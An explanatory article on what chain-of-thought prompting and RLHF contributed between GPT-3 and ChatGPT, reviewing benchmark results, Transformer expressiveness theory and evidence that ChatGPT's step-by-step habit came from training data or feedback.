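# Chain-of-Thought Prompting and Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: What Changed from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

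## BERT, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and the two changes said to separate them

Chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are techniques for getting better answers from large language models, which write text by predicting it piece by piece. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user words the input so that the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Developers use RLHF by asking people to compare a model's outputs, then training the model further on their choices. Both techniques became widely known with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. *A Brief Overview of ChatGPT* (Wu, He and colleagues, May 2023) cites a UBS report that put ChatGPT's monthly users above 100 million by the end of January 2023.

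Accounts of ChatGPT often start from two earlier models: BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, and GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. All three are Transformers, a type of neural network. Training gives them their abilities by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. The models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a description of each token using other tokens, both near and distant. BERT uses the text on both sides of a token, while the GPT models use only the text to its left. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, noted that apart from this difference, the smaller of their two models was nearly identical in design to OpenAI's first GPT. Even so, people came to use the two families in very different ways.

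### BERT: filling in blanks

BERT learns from a fill-in-the-blank exercise on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens in each passage at random, and the model has to predict the originals from the words before and after them. After each batch, the program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. The blanks are needed because a network that reads an intact sentence in both directions would indirectly see the word it had to predict. Devlin and colleagues replaced only 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol, because the symbol doesn't appear in the texts that people later give the model. They swapped another 10% for random tokens and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They also trained the model on pairs of sentences to predict whether the second followed the first in the source or came from somewhere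 else in the corpus.

The result is a network that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token and one for the input as a whole. The vectors don't perform a task on their own, so a developer adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the model, continuing its training on labelled examples of a single task. For sorting film reviews into positive and negative, the new layer has one row of weights per label. Multiplying the whole-input vector by those rows gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For answering questions, the developer supplies a passage with each question, and the output layer scores every token as a possible start or end of the answer. The answer is copied word for word from the passage.

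This worked very well by the standards of 2018 and took little computing. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised chip. But the tasks in their main benchmark came with between 2,500 and 392,000 labelled examples each, and every task needed its own altered copy of the model. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Kalyan, 2023) lists both the labelling and the separate copies as drawbacks of the approach.

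### GPT-3: predicting what comes next

GPT-3's training has a single exercise, which is to predict the next token from all the tokens before it. In symbols, the model splits the probability of a whole text into a chain of such predictions:

p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability that this product assigns to real text, which in GPT-3's case was 300 billion tokens. To write text, the model computes probabilities for the next token, a program picks a token and adds it to the end, and the process repeats. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, roughly 500 times as many as the larger BERT. The version published in 2020 was a base model, meaning it was trained only to predict the next token.

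In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wanted to avoid needing a separate training set for every task. Many useful tasks, such as criticising a short story, have no large set of labelled examples, and a model fine-tuned on a narrow set can pick up accidental patterns that fail elsewhere. They pointed out that people usually need only an instruction or a couple of examples, so they put the task into the model's input. A prompt for translation might have the line "Translate English to French", a few English words each followed by its French equivalent, and then an English word with a blank after it, so that the most likely continuation is the missing translation.

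"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" calls prompting few-shot when the prompt contains several worked examples (typically 10 to 100, as many as fit into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens), one-shot when it contains one, and zero-shot when it contains only an instruction. More examples generally helped. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched the best fine-tuned models that also answered without consulting documents. GPT-3 still did poorly on some other tests, including tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

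### One request, three models

Suppose someone types "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old."

BERT, as ordinarily used, cannot comply with a request to explain Apollo 11 to a six-year-old. With only its pre-training, it could guess a word blanked out of the request. A copy fine-tuned for the purpose could label the request as a history question. It could also be fine-tuned to take an encyclopaedia article on Apollo 11 and mark the sentence that comes closest to an answer, though that sentence was probably not written for a six-year-old.

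GPT-3 could write the explanation, but its training did not particularly favor doing so. On the web, a line like this one might well appear in a list of similar assignments, where the likely next line is another assignment, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT* (2023), a paper for physics teachers, explains that a plain language model is generally more likely to continue an instruction than to carry it out. A user of GPT-3 could work around this by writing two or three other requests, each followed by a simple explanation, and putting the moon landing request last. Even without examples, GPT-3 scored 64.3% on TriviaQA, so it often did answer a question when the user put it in a suitable format.

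ChatGPT answers the request as typed, with a few simple sentences about astronauts and a rocket, and the user can then ask for a shorter version. OpenAI's launch post (2022) illustrates the difference with a harder case, in which the user asks about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had already fine-tuned with human feedback, accepted the premise and described how excited Columbus was to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then offered to imagine the visit. Companies pick flattering samples for a launch, so the pair illustrates what OpenAI was aiming at but gives little evidence of how often it succeeded.

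### The claim, and who makes it

The main events fall within about four years:

- October 2018: Google researchers publish BERT.
- May 2020: OpenAI publishes GPT-3.
- January 2022: Google researchers publish chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI introduces InstructGPT in the same month, by the dating in *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).
- Early 2022: OpenAI finishes training the model, one of its GPT-3.5 series, from which it later makes ChatGPT.
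- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

Chain-of-thought prompting and InstructGPT thus arrived together, ten months before ChatGPT, which may be part of the reason why later writers pair them. (RLHF itself is older. OpenAI's launch post cites a 2020 paper that used human feedback to train models to summarise.)

*A Comprehensive Survey on Pretrained Foundation Models: A History from BERT to ChatGPT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) explicitly pairs reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with chain-of-thought prompting. Zhou, Li and colleagues expect ChatGPT's success to bring "a shift of training paradigm" towards instruction aligning techniques, such as reinforcement learning, prompt tuning and chain of thought. They then introduce "RLHF and Chain-of-Thoughts, which are applied in PFMs, such as ChatGPT" (PFMs are pretrained foundation models). The purpose, they write, is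 to produce outputs that better match human preferences and do less harm. The survey thus credits both techniques with aligning ChatGPT with what people want. Kalyan also describes large language models in general as aligned to human preferences, but credits this to a further stage of training after text prediction. In Kalyan's account, an aligned model acts on the user's explicit intentions, such as following an instruction, and on implicit ones, such as staying truthful and avoiding bias.

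Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023) make the first claim more bluntly in another survey, *A Survey on ChatGPT*, writing that "ChatGPT employs chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting". They also name RLHF among the "new technologies" that ChatGPT integrates. Wu and colleagues are more careful. They list ChatGPT's core techniques as large language models, in-context learning (their term for what a model does with examples in its prompt) and RLHF. They place chain of thought under in-context learning, as one of the technologies that "promote the success of large models". They also warn that OpenAI had not shared the technical details, so they relied on public information and what was known about InstructGPT.

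OpenAI's launch post, the most direct public information on ChatGPT's training, supports only one of the two changes, since it never mentions chain of thought. "We trained this model using Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", OpenAI wrote, with the same methods as InstructGPT and slight differences in data collection. The post describes supervised fine-tuning on conversations that human trainers wrote, a reward model built from the trainers' rankings, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, describes the announcement as "very clear about the role of RLHF".

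The launch post does not mention chain of thought, but this is only weak evidence that it played no part, because the post also omits the model's size and the contents of its training data. Zhou and colleagues list the same stages as the post when they describe step by step how OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT, and they do not mention chain of thought there either.

Teaching materials also differ in which techniques they single out. *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also names "two core techniques" behind ChatGPT, the Transformer and next-token training, but GPT-3 already had both. *Pre-training and large language models (LLMs)* (2024), a lecture from Princeton's course on language processing, covers chain-of-thought prompting in the part on GPT-3. Its slide on what was new in ChatGPT lists training on code, supervised instruction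 tuning (fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions) and RLHF.

### Changing the input and changing the model

Princeton's arrangement separates prompting from training, a distinction that the phrase "instruction aligning" doesn't make clear. A language model with weights θ assigns a probability p_θ(y | x) to each possible output y for an input x. Prompting changes only x, while training changes θ.

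Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the model's input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook since updated to cover it, classes it as "an in-context learning method". The user's examples show a question, the reasoning and the answer, whereas an ordinary few-shot prompt shows only the question and answer. Sometimes the user needs no examples and just adds "Let's think step by step". The word "learning" can mislead. Brown and colleagues also used it for few-shot prompting, but they stated in their definition that "no weight updates are allowed", and they left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one it met during training. Either way, the weights stay the same, so the next user gets an unchanged model.

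Only the developer could apply RLHF to a model like GPT-3, because it requires access to the weights, a supply of human judgements and the computing power to train on them. Its effects, including any faults introduced by bad training, then appear in every conversation, whether or not the user has heard of RLHF or wants them.

Chain-of-thought prompting cannot be the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, because it is a way of writing prompts that works on both models. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could use it, and researchers had done so months before ChatGPT came out.

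Chain-of-thought reasoning could still have got into ChatGPT indirectly. OpenAI might have put a hidden instruction to reason in steps before every user's message, though the launch post doesn't mention one. Or the training examples might have included worked steps, which the model learned to write unprompted. Zhou and colleagues say that developers can fine-tune models on written-out reasoning, and report that this made a model slightly less harmful. However, their source for that result is Constitutional AI, the method that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic used for its model Claude. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes "emergent" chain of thought, which a prompt draws out of a large base model, from "trained" chain of thought, which reinforcement learning builds in and which appears however the user words the question. Whether the ChatGPT of November 2022 had any of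 the trained kind depends on what its trainers wrote in their example conversations, which OpenAI has not published.

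## How chain-of-thought prompting works and what it did for GPT-3

Chain-of-thought prompting grew out of work on maths word problems. Researchers had already trained models on problems with written-out solutions, which helped, but good solutions are expensive to collect. Few-shot prompting needed no training set, but it did badly on problems that take several steps, and bigger models were often not much better at them. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang et al., 2022) combined the two ideas by using few-shot prompts whose examples include the reasoning that leads to the answer.

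### One problem, with and without the steps

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" opens with an example about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Before this question, the prompt gives one solved problem, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of three. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the solution to Roger's problem gives only the total, 11. The model follows the pattern and answers the apple question with only a number, 27, but the correct answer is 9.

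In the chain-of-thought version, the solution shows that Roger starts with 5 balls, that two cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model follows this pattern too, writing that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remained after lunch and that 3 + 6 = 9, then giving the answer 9.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples by hand and used them on four of their five sets of maths problems. The fifth set was multiple choice and had its own four examples. When two co-authors independently wrote their own reasoning for the same examples, the maths scores moved by a few points but stayed far above those of the ordinary prompt. The wording mattered more on a toy task about flipping coins, where the model scored 99.6% with one co-author's examples and 71.4% with another's.

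A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, did without the examples. Their prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step". Since no example shows the model how to finish, its answer could turn up anywhere in the text, so they query the model twice. On the apple problem, a successful run would go like this:

1. The program sends the question with the phrase at the end. The model continues with the reasoning: 3 apples left after lunch, then 9 after the purchase.
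2. The program joins the question, the phrase and the model's reasoning into one longer prompt and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model continues with 9, and a script picks out the first number it finds.

In the notation used earlier, a model given an ordinary prompt x draws its answer a directly from p_θ(a | x). With a chain of thought, the model first draws steps z from p_θ(z | x), then draws the answer from p_θ(a | x, z). The method helps when the steps make the right answer more likely, but bad steps can lead the model to a wrong one.

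Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems. Only phrases that encouraged reasoning raised the score much above the 17.7% reached with no phrase. "Let's think step by step" scored highest, at 78.7%, and "Let's think" reached 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%.

### Why written steps help a left-to-right model

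A Transformer passes every token through a fixed number of layers, 96 in the largest GPT-3. Each layer can use what the layer below computed for the same token and for earlier ones. If a result is ready only at the final layer, the layers processing later tokens can't use it unless the model writes it out as text. The model can therefore do many calculations in parallel, but only a limited number in sequence without writing out intermediate results. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) argues that tasks with a lot of sequential computation should therefore require a chain of thought.

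The model gets around the limit by writing tokens. Once it has written "3" after "23 − 20 =", that 3 is part of the input when the next prediction starts from the bottom layer, and the model only has to add 3 and 6. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the network's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the number of tokens written.

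They also proved that the difference can be decisive. One of their tasks is to evaluate an arithmetic expression with brackets, using whole numbers modulo a prime so that each number fits in one token. The proof treats a Transformer as a circuit and relies on two standard classes of problems:

- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve at any input length, using gates that can take majority votes. The number of gates may grow only as a polynomial (a fixed power) of the input length.
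- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve if their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

A Transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, assuming it stores numbers with realistic precision. Evaluating arithmetic expressions is at least as hard as any problem in NC¹. If the two classes differ, a Transformer that answers immediately with a fixed number of layers will get some expressions wrong once the input is long enough, even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. Feng and colleagues showed that a Transformer that writes out its steps needs only five layers, and that its width does not have to grow with the input.

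Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a Transformer depends on the number of steps it may write for an input of n tokens:

| Steps allowed | What a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, which is at most a slight gain |
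| About n | Every task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, such as following the order of five objects through a long series of swaps |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems that a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time |

Behind the table is a general result about t(n), the number of steps allowed:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

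The left side means that a Transformer can imitate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing t steps. The right side means that the Transformer cannot solve problems that need much more memory than its written text takes up.

The positive results in the table assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified design. The negative results depend on unproven conjectures such as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a 2026 survey, still describes the larger classes only as "believed to be significantly more powerful". The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them.

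Feng and colleagues tested that last point by training small Transformers from scratch on four tasks, with a million examples in each dataset. Models trained on the steps reached nearly perfect accuracy with only three layers, while those trained on the answers alone mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers. The experiment doesn't explain why a phrase in the prompt is enough to make GPT-3 produce useful steps, since these models were trained to produce them.

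The theory also doesn't explain why writing out the steps helped GPT-3 with the apple problem. The theorems are about inputs that grow without limit, but the apple problem takes only two operations, which a model with 96 layers should be able to handle. A likelier explanation is that GPT-3's training text contained many examples of each small step, such as 3 + 6 = 9, but few of the whole calculation done in one step.

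### Why BERT gains nothing

Chain-of-thought prompting, as ordinarily used, doesn't help a BERT-style model. The model never adds tokens to its own input, so it has no second pass in which to use an intermediate result. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a film review would only give the classifier five more words of input. In its review of the theory, *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) accordingly describes the work on chain of thought as research on decoder-only models, the type that includes GPT.

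The obstacle to chain-of-thought prompting in BERT is that it has no loop feeding its output back in as input. Reading in both directions would not rule out such a loop. Feng and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a Transformer encoder, the type of network BERT is, runs computer programs once it has that loop. But BERT isn't trained to work that way. Its size would probably be a problem too, because the larger BERT has about 340 million weights, and GPT-style models of about that size did worse when they wrote out their steps.

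### How much the steps helped, and at what size

Wei and colleagues' main test was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems with 1,319 test questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three families of models, OpenAI's GPT and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. The GPT sizes are presumed because OpenAI had not published them for the versions tested.

| Model | Weights | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
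|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT (text-davinci-002) | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

The largest GPT and PaLM models both tripled their scores. PaLM's 56.9% slightly beat the previous record of 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its solutions.

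The smallest models scored lower with chain-of-thought prompting. Wei and colleagues found that these models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and sometimes never reached an answer. They concluded that the method only helps at around 100 billion weights, but their results suggest a much less sharp threshold, since the 62-billion PaLM also tripled its score. With steps, it did twice as well as a LaMDA model more than double its size, so something besides size must matter. Wei and colleagues note that larger models usually also get more training. Developers have since lowered the threshold, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it keeps falling as they fine-tune models to reason in steps.

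Chain-of-thought prompting helped more on harder problems. On the easiest word problems in another collection, which need a single operation, the largest GPT model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 88.8% when it wrote out its steps. On the harder MultiArith problems, its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 91.7%.

Kojima and colleagues found that adding the zero-shot phrase to a question also helped text-davinci-002. Its MultiArith score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, and its GSM8K score roughly quadrupled, from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompts with eight worked examples scored higher still, at 93.0% and 48.7% respectively.

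### Which GPT-3?

Both papers call text-davinci-002 a version of GPT-3, but it was not the model OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI had already tuned it to follow instructions, and later listed it in the GPT-3.5 series, which ChatGPT also came from. The best-known figures for "GPT-3" therefore describe an intermediate model between the original GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

Fortunately, an appendix to *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* has results for the original model on MultiArith. It also covers text-davinci-001, an earlier version that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

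| Prompt | Original GPT-3 (2020) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with steps | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

The first column is the best evidence of what chain-of-thought prompting did for the original GPT-3. This 2020 base model, trained without human feedback, solved more than five times as many problems when its eight examples included the steps. It could therefore solve some problems step by step before anyone trained it to be helpful. Even with the best prompt, though, it got more than half of the problems wrong, and most schoolchildren can do them.

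The other two columns show how much the result depends on the model. With the same phrase, "Let's think step by step", the score rises from 19.0% to 78.7%, entirely because OpenAI changed the weights. Instruction tuning may explain part of the difference. Compared with the original model, text-davinci-001 did far better with the phrase alone but somewhat worse with the eight worked examples. This would be expected if the tuning had mainly made the model more likely to act on an instruction and had done little for its arithmetic. However, the comparison uses only one set of 600 problems, and Kojima and colleagues ran each few-shot prompt once. Text-davinci-002 also differed in other ways, including training on code, which may have improved its reasoning.

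### What the steps contribute

A chain of thought includes an equation, gives the model more tokens to compute with, and might remind it of relevant facts. Wei and colleagues used three altered prompts to test separately whether each of these effects explains why chains of thought help. The GSM8K scores below are for the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA, which got 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with examples that included full reasoning.

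In the equation-only test, the examples showed just the equation before the answer. The model scored 5.4% on GSM8K, so the benefit there doesn't come merely from writing an equation down. Wei and colleagues think the questions are too complicated for the model to turn into an equation without first working through them in sentences. On a set of easier problems, the equation alone raised the score from 43.2% to 50.1%, about half the gain from full reasoning.

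In the **dots-only** test, the model wrote one dot for each character in the equation, then the answer. The dots gave it extra tokens to process but no content, and it scored 6.4%, so more computation alone was not enough for this model. The theory suggests this is because a dot carries no result back to the bottom layer, so the network can do more calculations in parallel but can't build one result on another.

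Whether dots help depends partly on the model's age. According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 gained nothing from such filler either, although Transformers can learn to use it on certain artificial tasks. Filler does help newer models. In the blog post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler such as a string of counting numbers raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51% on competition maths problems that it had to answer immediately. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek improved with filler from 54% to about 72% on one kind of addition problem, but only from 21.1% to 24.1% on a harder kind.

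One test put the reasoning after the answer in each example. The score fell to 6.1%, no better than with ordinary examples. This suggests that the reasoning doesn't help just by calling up useful knowledge, since the order would then have made little difference. The effect was clearest on the coin-flip task, where the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. LaMDA got 99.6% with the reasoning first and 50.2% with the reasoning last, about what guessing would achieve.

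So in these models, the gain came from meaningful steps written before the answer. Wei and colleagues also read a sample of LaMDA's reasoning on GSM8K. Of 50 correct answers, at least 48 rested on sound reasoning. Of 50 wrong ones, a little under half had only a small slip, such as a calculation error or a missing step, and the rest showed a misunderstanding of the problem or incoherent reasoning. With text-davinci-002, sending every calculation to an external calculator raised the GSM8K score only from 46.9% to 49.6%, so most of its remaining errors were not arithmetic errors.

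### Which tasks gain and which do not

Kojima and colleagues' results already hinted that the benefits were narrow. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, the step-by-step phrase lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question was about where a well-used toy car is likely to be. When the model answered directly, it picked "child's room", the expected answer. With the phrase added, the model generated text placing the car in a child's room and the room in a house, and it picked "house".

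On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts, the apparent gain from the phrase came from how Kojima and colleagues asked for the answer. With one wording, accuracy rose from 12.7%, far worse than guessing, to 54.8%. With a slightly different wording, the model scored 54.3% without the reasoning and 52.3% with it.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, studied the question on a much larger scale. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks combined, the average rose only from 56.1% with direct answers to 56.8% with chain of thought. Even that small difference overstates the benefit, because writing out the steps uses extra computing that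 could instead be used to ask the question several times.

Their own experiments, with 14 models and 20 datasets, also showed large gains on maths and formal logic and almost none on common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

To find out why, Sprague and colleagues split problem-solving into planning and execution. The model first wrote a plan in a formal language, which for maths was a short Python program. Then the model either gave the program's result at once or worked through the program step by step, or an ordinary computer ran it. Working through the plan step by step helped much more than just having one, and letting the computer run it was usually best. They describe chain of thought as a "poor (but universal) approximation" to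 such tools. This fits the theory well, since a single pass through the network is bad at carrying out a long series of small operations, and deciding where a toy car belongs doesn't require one.

Chain-of-thought prompts are much less useful for newer models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) tested them on reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length before answering. Worked examples from the test datasets made these models significantly worse, and the zero-shot phrase helped only a little. The paper's explanation is that the models no longer learn anything they need from the examples, and that having to match the examples' style and format distracts them from solving the problem.

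## How step-by-step reasoning moved from the prompt into training

In early 2023, ChatGPT usually showed worked steps when given a maths word problem, even if the user hadn't asked for them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, measured how much these steps helped on 12 sets of reasoning questions, shortly after OpenAI released the ChatGPT API. Their experiment separates the effect of the steps from the effect of the instruction to write them.

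### ChatGPT with and without the instruction

Chen and colleagues put every question to ChatGPT in three ways. To get an immediate answer, they ended the prompt with a phrase such as "the answer (Arabic numerals) is", which left no room for steps. In the question-only condition, they sent just the question, let the model reply freely and extracted a final answer with a second query, as Kojima and colleagues had done. The third condition was the same, except that "Let's think step by step" followed the question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

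| Questions | GPT-3, immediate answer | GPT-3, told to reason | ChatGPT, immediate answer | ChatGPT, question only | ChatGPT, told to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 17.7 | 78.7 | 79.0 | 91.8 | 96.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 10.4 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 75.8 | 74.4 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 22.4 | 33.5 | 31.1 | 53.5 | 53.9 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 58.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 78.1 |
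| AddSub (arithmetic) | 72.2 | 69.6 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 81.8 |
| SingleEq (arithmetic) | 74.6 | 78.0 | 87.8 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8 | 64.6 | 74.0 | 73.2 | 68.3 |
| StrategyQA | 12.7 | 54.8 | 63.1 | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Working out dates | 49.3 | 67.5 | 46.1 | 68.0 | 70.7 |
| Joining last letters of words | 0.2 | 57.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 70.4 |
| Coin flips | 12.8 | 91.4 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 34.0 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 31.3 | 52.4 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 58.9 |

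The GPT-3 columns match the scores Kojima and colleagues published for text-davinci-002, so "GPT-3" here again means the version OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions. The table has no question-only scores for it. Chen and colleagues give just one example, a problem about a tower of coloured blocks. Text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, each gave a wrong number and showed no working, while ChatGPT set up an equation and solved it.

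Writing out reasoning steps helped ChatGPT about as much as it had helped GPT-3. On GSM8K, GPT-3 scored 30.3 points higher when instructed to write steps, and ChatGPT scored 31.8 points higher when it could reply freely than when it had to answer immediately. Adding an instruction to reason gave ChatGPT no further gain, and it lowered the score on four of the six maths sets by 0.9 to 5.5 points.

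The results were different on the puzzles. ChatGPT joined the last letters of words correctly 2.6% of the time when given only the question, and 70.4% of the time when also told to go step by step. In a sample question about three friends swapping balls, it immediately named the wrong colour without the instruction. With the instruction, it reached the right answer, although it got one friend's ball wrong in the last swap. So it could write useful steps for these tasks too, but it generally didn't without the prompt.

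The coin-flip scores are hard to trust because ChatGPT got 34.0% even with the instruction, while guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50%. Many of its replies probably contained no clear yes or no for the scoring script to find.

### Had ChatGPT trained on worked solutions?

Chen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT on arithmetic questions paired with an instruction to reason, and that the model had memorised the pairing. It would then follow the instruction on similar questions even when the prompt left it out. They suggest that outsiders could find out what a company trained on by checking which sets of questions no longer benefit from the instruction. They present the inference as plausible and call for more rigorous tests.

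One of their sample outputs supports it more directly than the scores do, though they don't comment on that output. When working out how many punches a boxer throws, ChatGPT wrote each calculation normally and then repeated it between double angle brackets. GSM8K's training solutions contain the same marks, which its creators added so that a calculator program could do the arithmetic. People don't normally write like this, so ChatGPT had very likely trained on text from GSM8K. As Chen and colleagues note, OpenAI reported mixing data from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems, into the training data for its next model, GPT-4.

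The marks don't show when the solutions entered ChatGPT's training data. GSM8K is public, so copies could have been in the ordinary web text used to train the model, long before anyone fine-tuned it to chat.

The scores fit the inference less well than Chen and colleagues suggest. They count the date questions among those ChatGPT had not trained on. But its score on them rose from 46.1% to 68.0% when it could reply freely, and the instruction added only 2.7 points more, much like the pattern on GSM8K. They count CommonsenseQA as training material because the instruction didn't help ChatGPT there, but it didn't help GPT-3 either, which fits the finding by Sprague and colleagues that steps rarely help with common-sense questions.

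Human feedback could also have produced the habit. If OpenAI's labellers preferred maths answers that showed their working, training on their rankings would have made such answers more common. Sums probably come up in chats far more often than letter-joining puzzles, so this would also explain why steps appear for sums but not for the puzzles. The tower of blocks question is a single example that counts slightly against this explanation, because OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-003 with human feedback, and that model answered with only a number.

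### Steps that base models already knew how to write

A third explanation does not depend on special data or preferences. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found that base models can already write out reasoning steps in reply to a plain question, but that the usual way of generating text hides them.

To get a model's best guess, a program normally picks the most probable token at each position. On a word problem, the first token picked this way often begins a direct answer, and the later tokens depend on it. Wang and Zhou instead had the program try each of the ten most probable first tokens, then continue each one as usual. They asked PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. The continuation from the most probable first token gave the wrong answer, odd. Another of the ten began with "1964" and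 gave the correct answer, even.

The program still has to choose among the ten. Wang and Zhou used the model's confidence in the final answer, which they defined as the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer:

Δ = (1/|answer|) · Σ [p(most likely token) − p(second most likely token)]

The direct answer about Cage's birth year had a confidence of 0.117, while the answer that began with 1964 had a confidence of 0.949. For 88 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, the most confident continuation contained a chain of thought. Choosing the continuation with the highest overall probability instead did worse than not branching at all.

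On the full GSM8K benchmark, this method raised PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2% without changing the prompt or the weights. A version of the same model that Google had tuned on instructions, including many worked solutions, scored 67.8%, so the base model could already achieve most of the improvement that came with tuning. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the base model's prompt scored higher than both, at 75.1%.

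The gains were smaller on artificial puzzles. Accuracy rose from 70% to 94% when a coin changed hands twice, but only from 48% to 55% when it changed hands four times. Wang and Zhou found that the base model could usually produce correct steps when a solution needed one or two, but became less reliable at three. They connect this to how often similar solutions appear in ordinary text. Worked letter-joining puzzles, for example, are far less common on the web than worked sums.

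This could explain ChatGPT's uneven behaviour without any memorised instruction. Fine-tuning would only need to have made the model slightly more likely to begin a maths answer with an explanation, and the rest would follow from pretraining. However, the result from PaLM-2 may not hold for GPT-3.5, and nobody outside OpenAI can run the same test on ChatGPT's base model. The calculator marks make it very likely that the training data included GSM8K, but the published evidence doesn't show whether GSM8K, the labellers or the base model contributed most to ChatGPT's habit of reasoning step by step.

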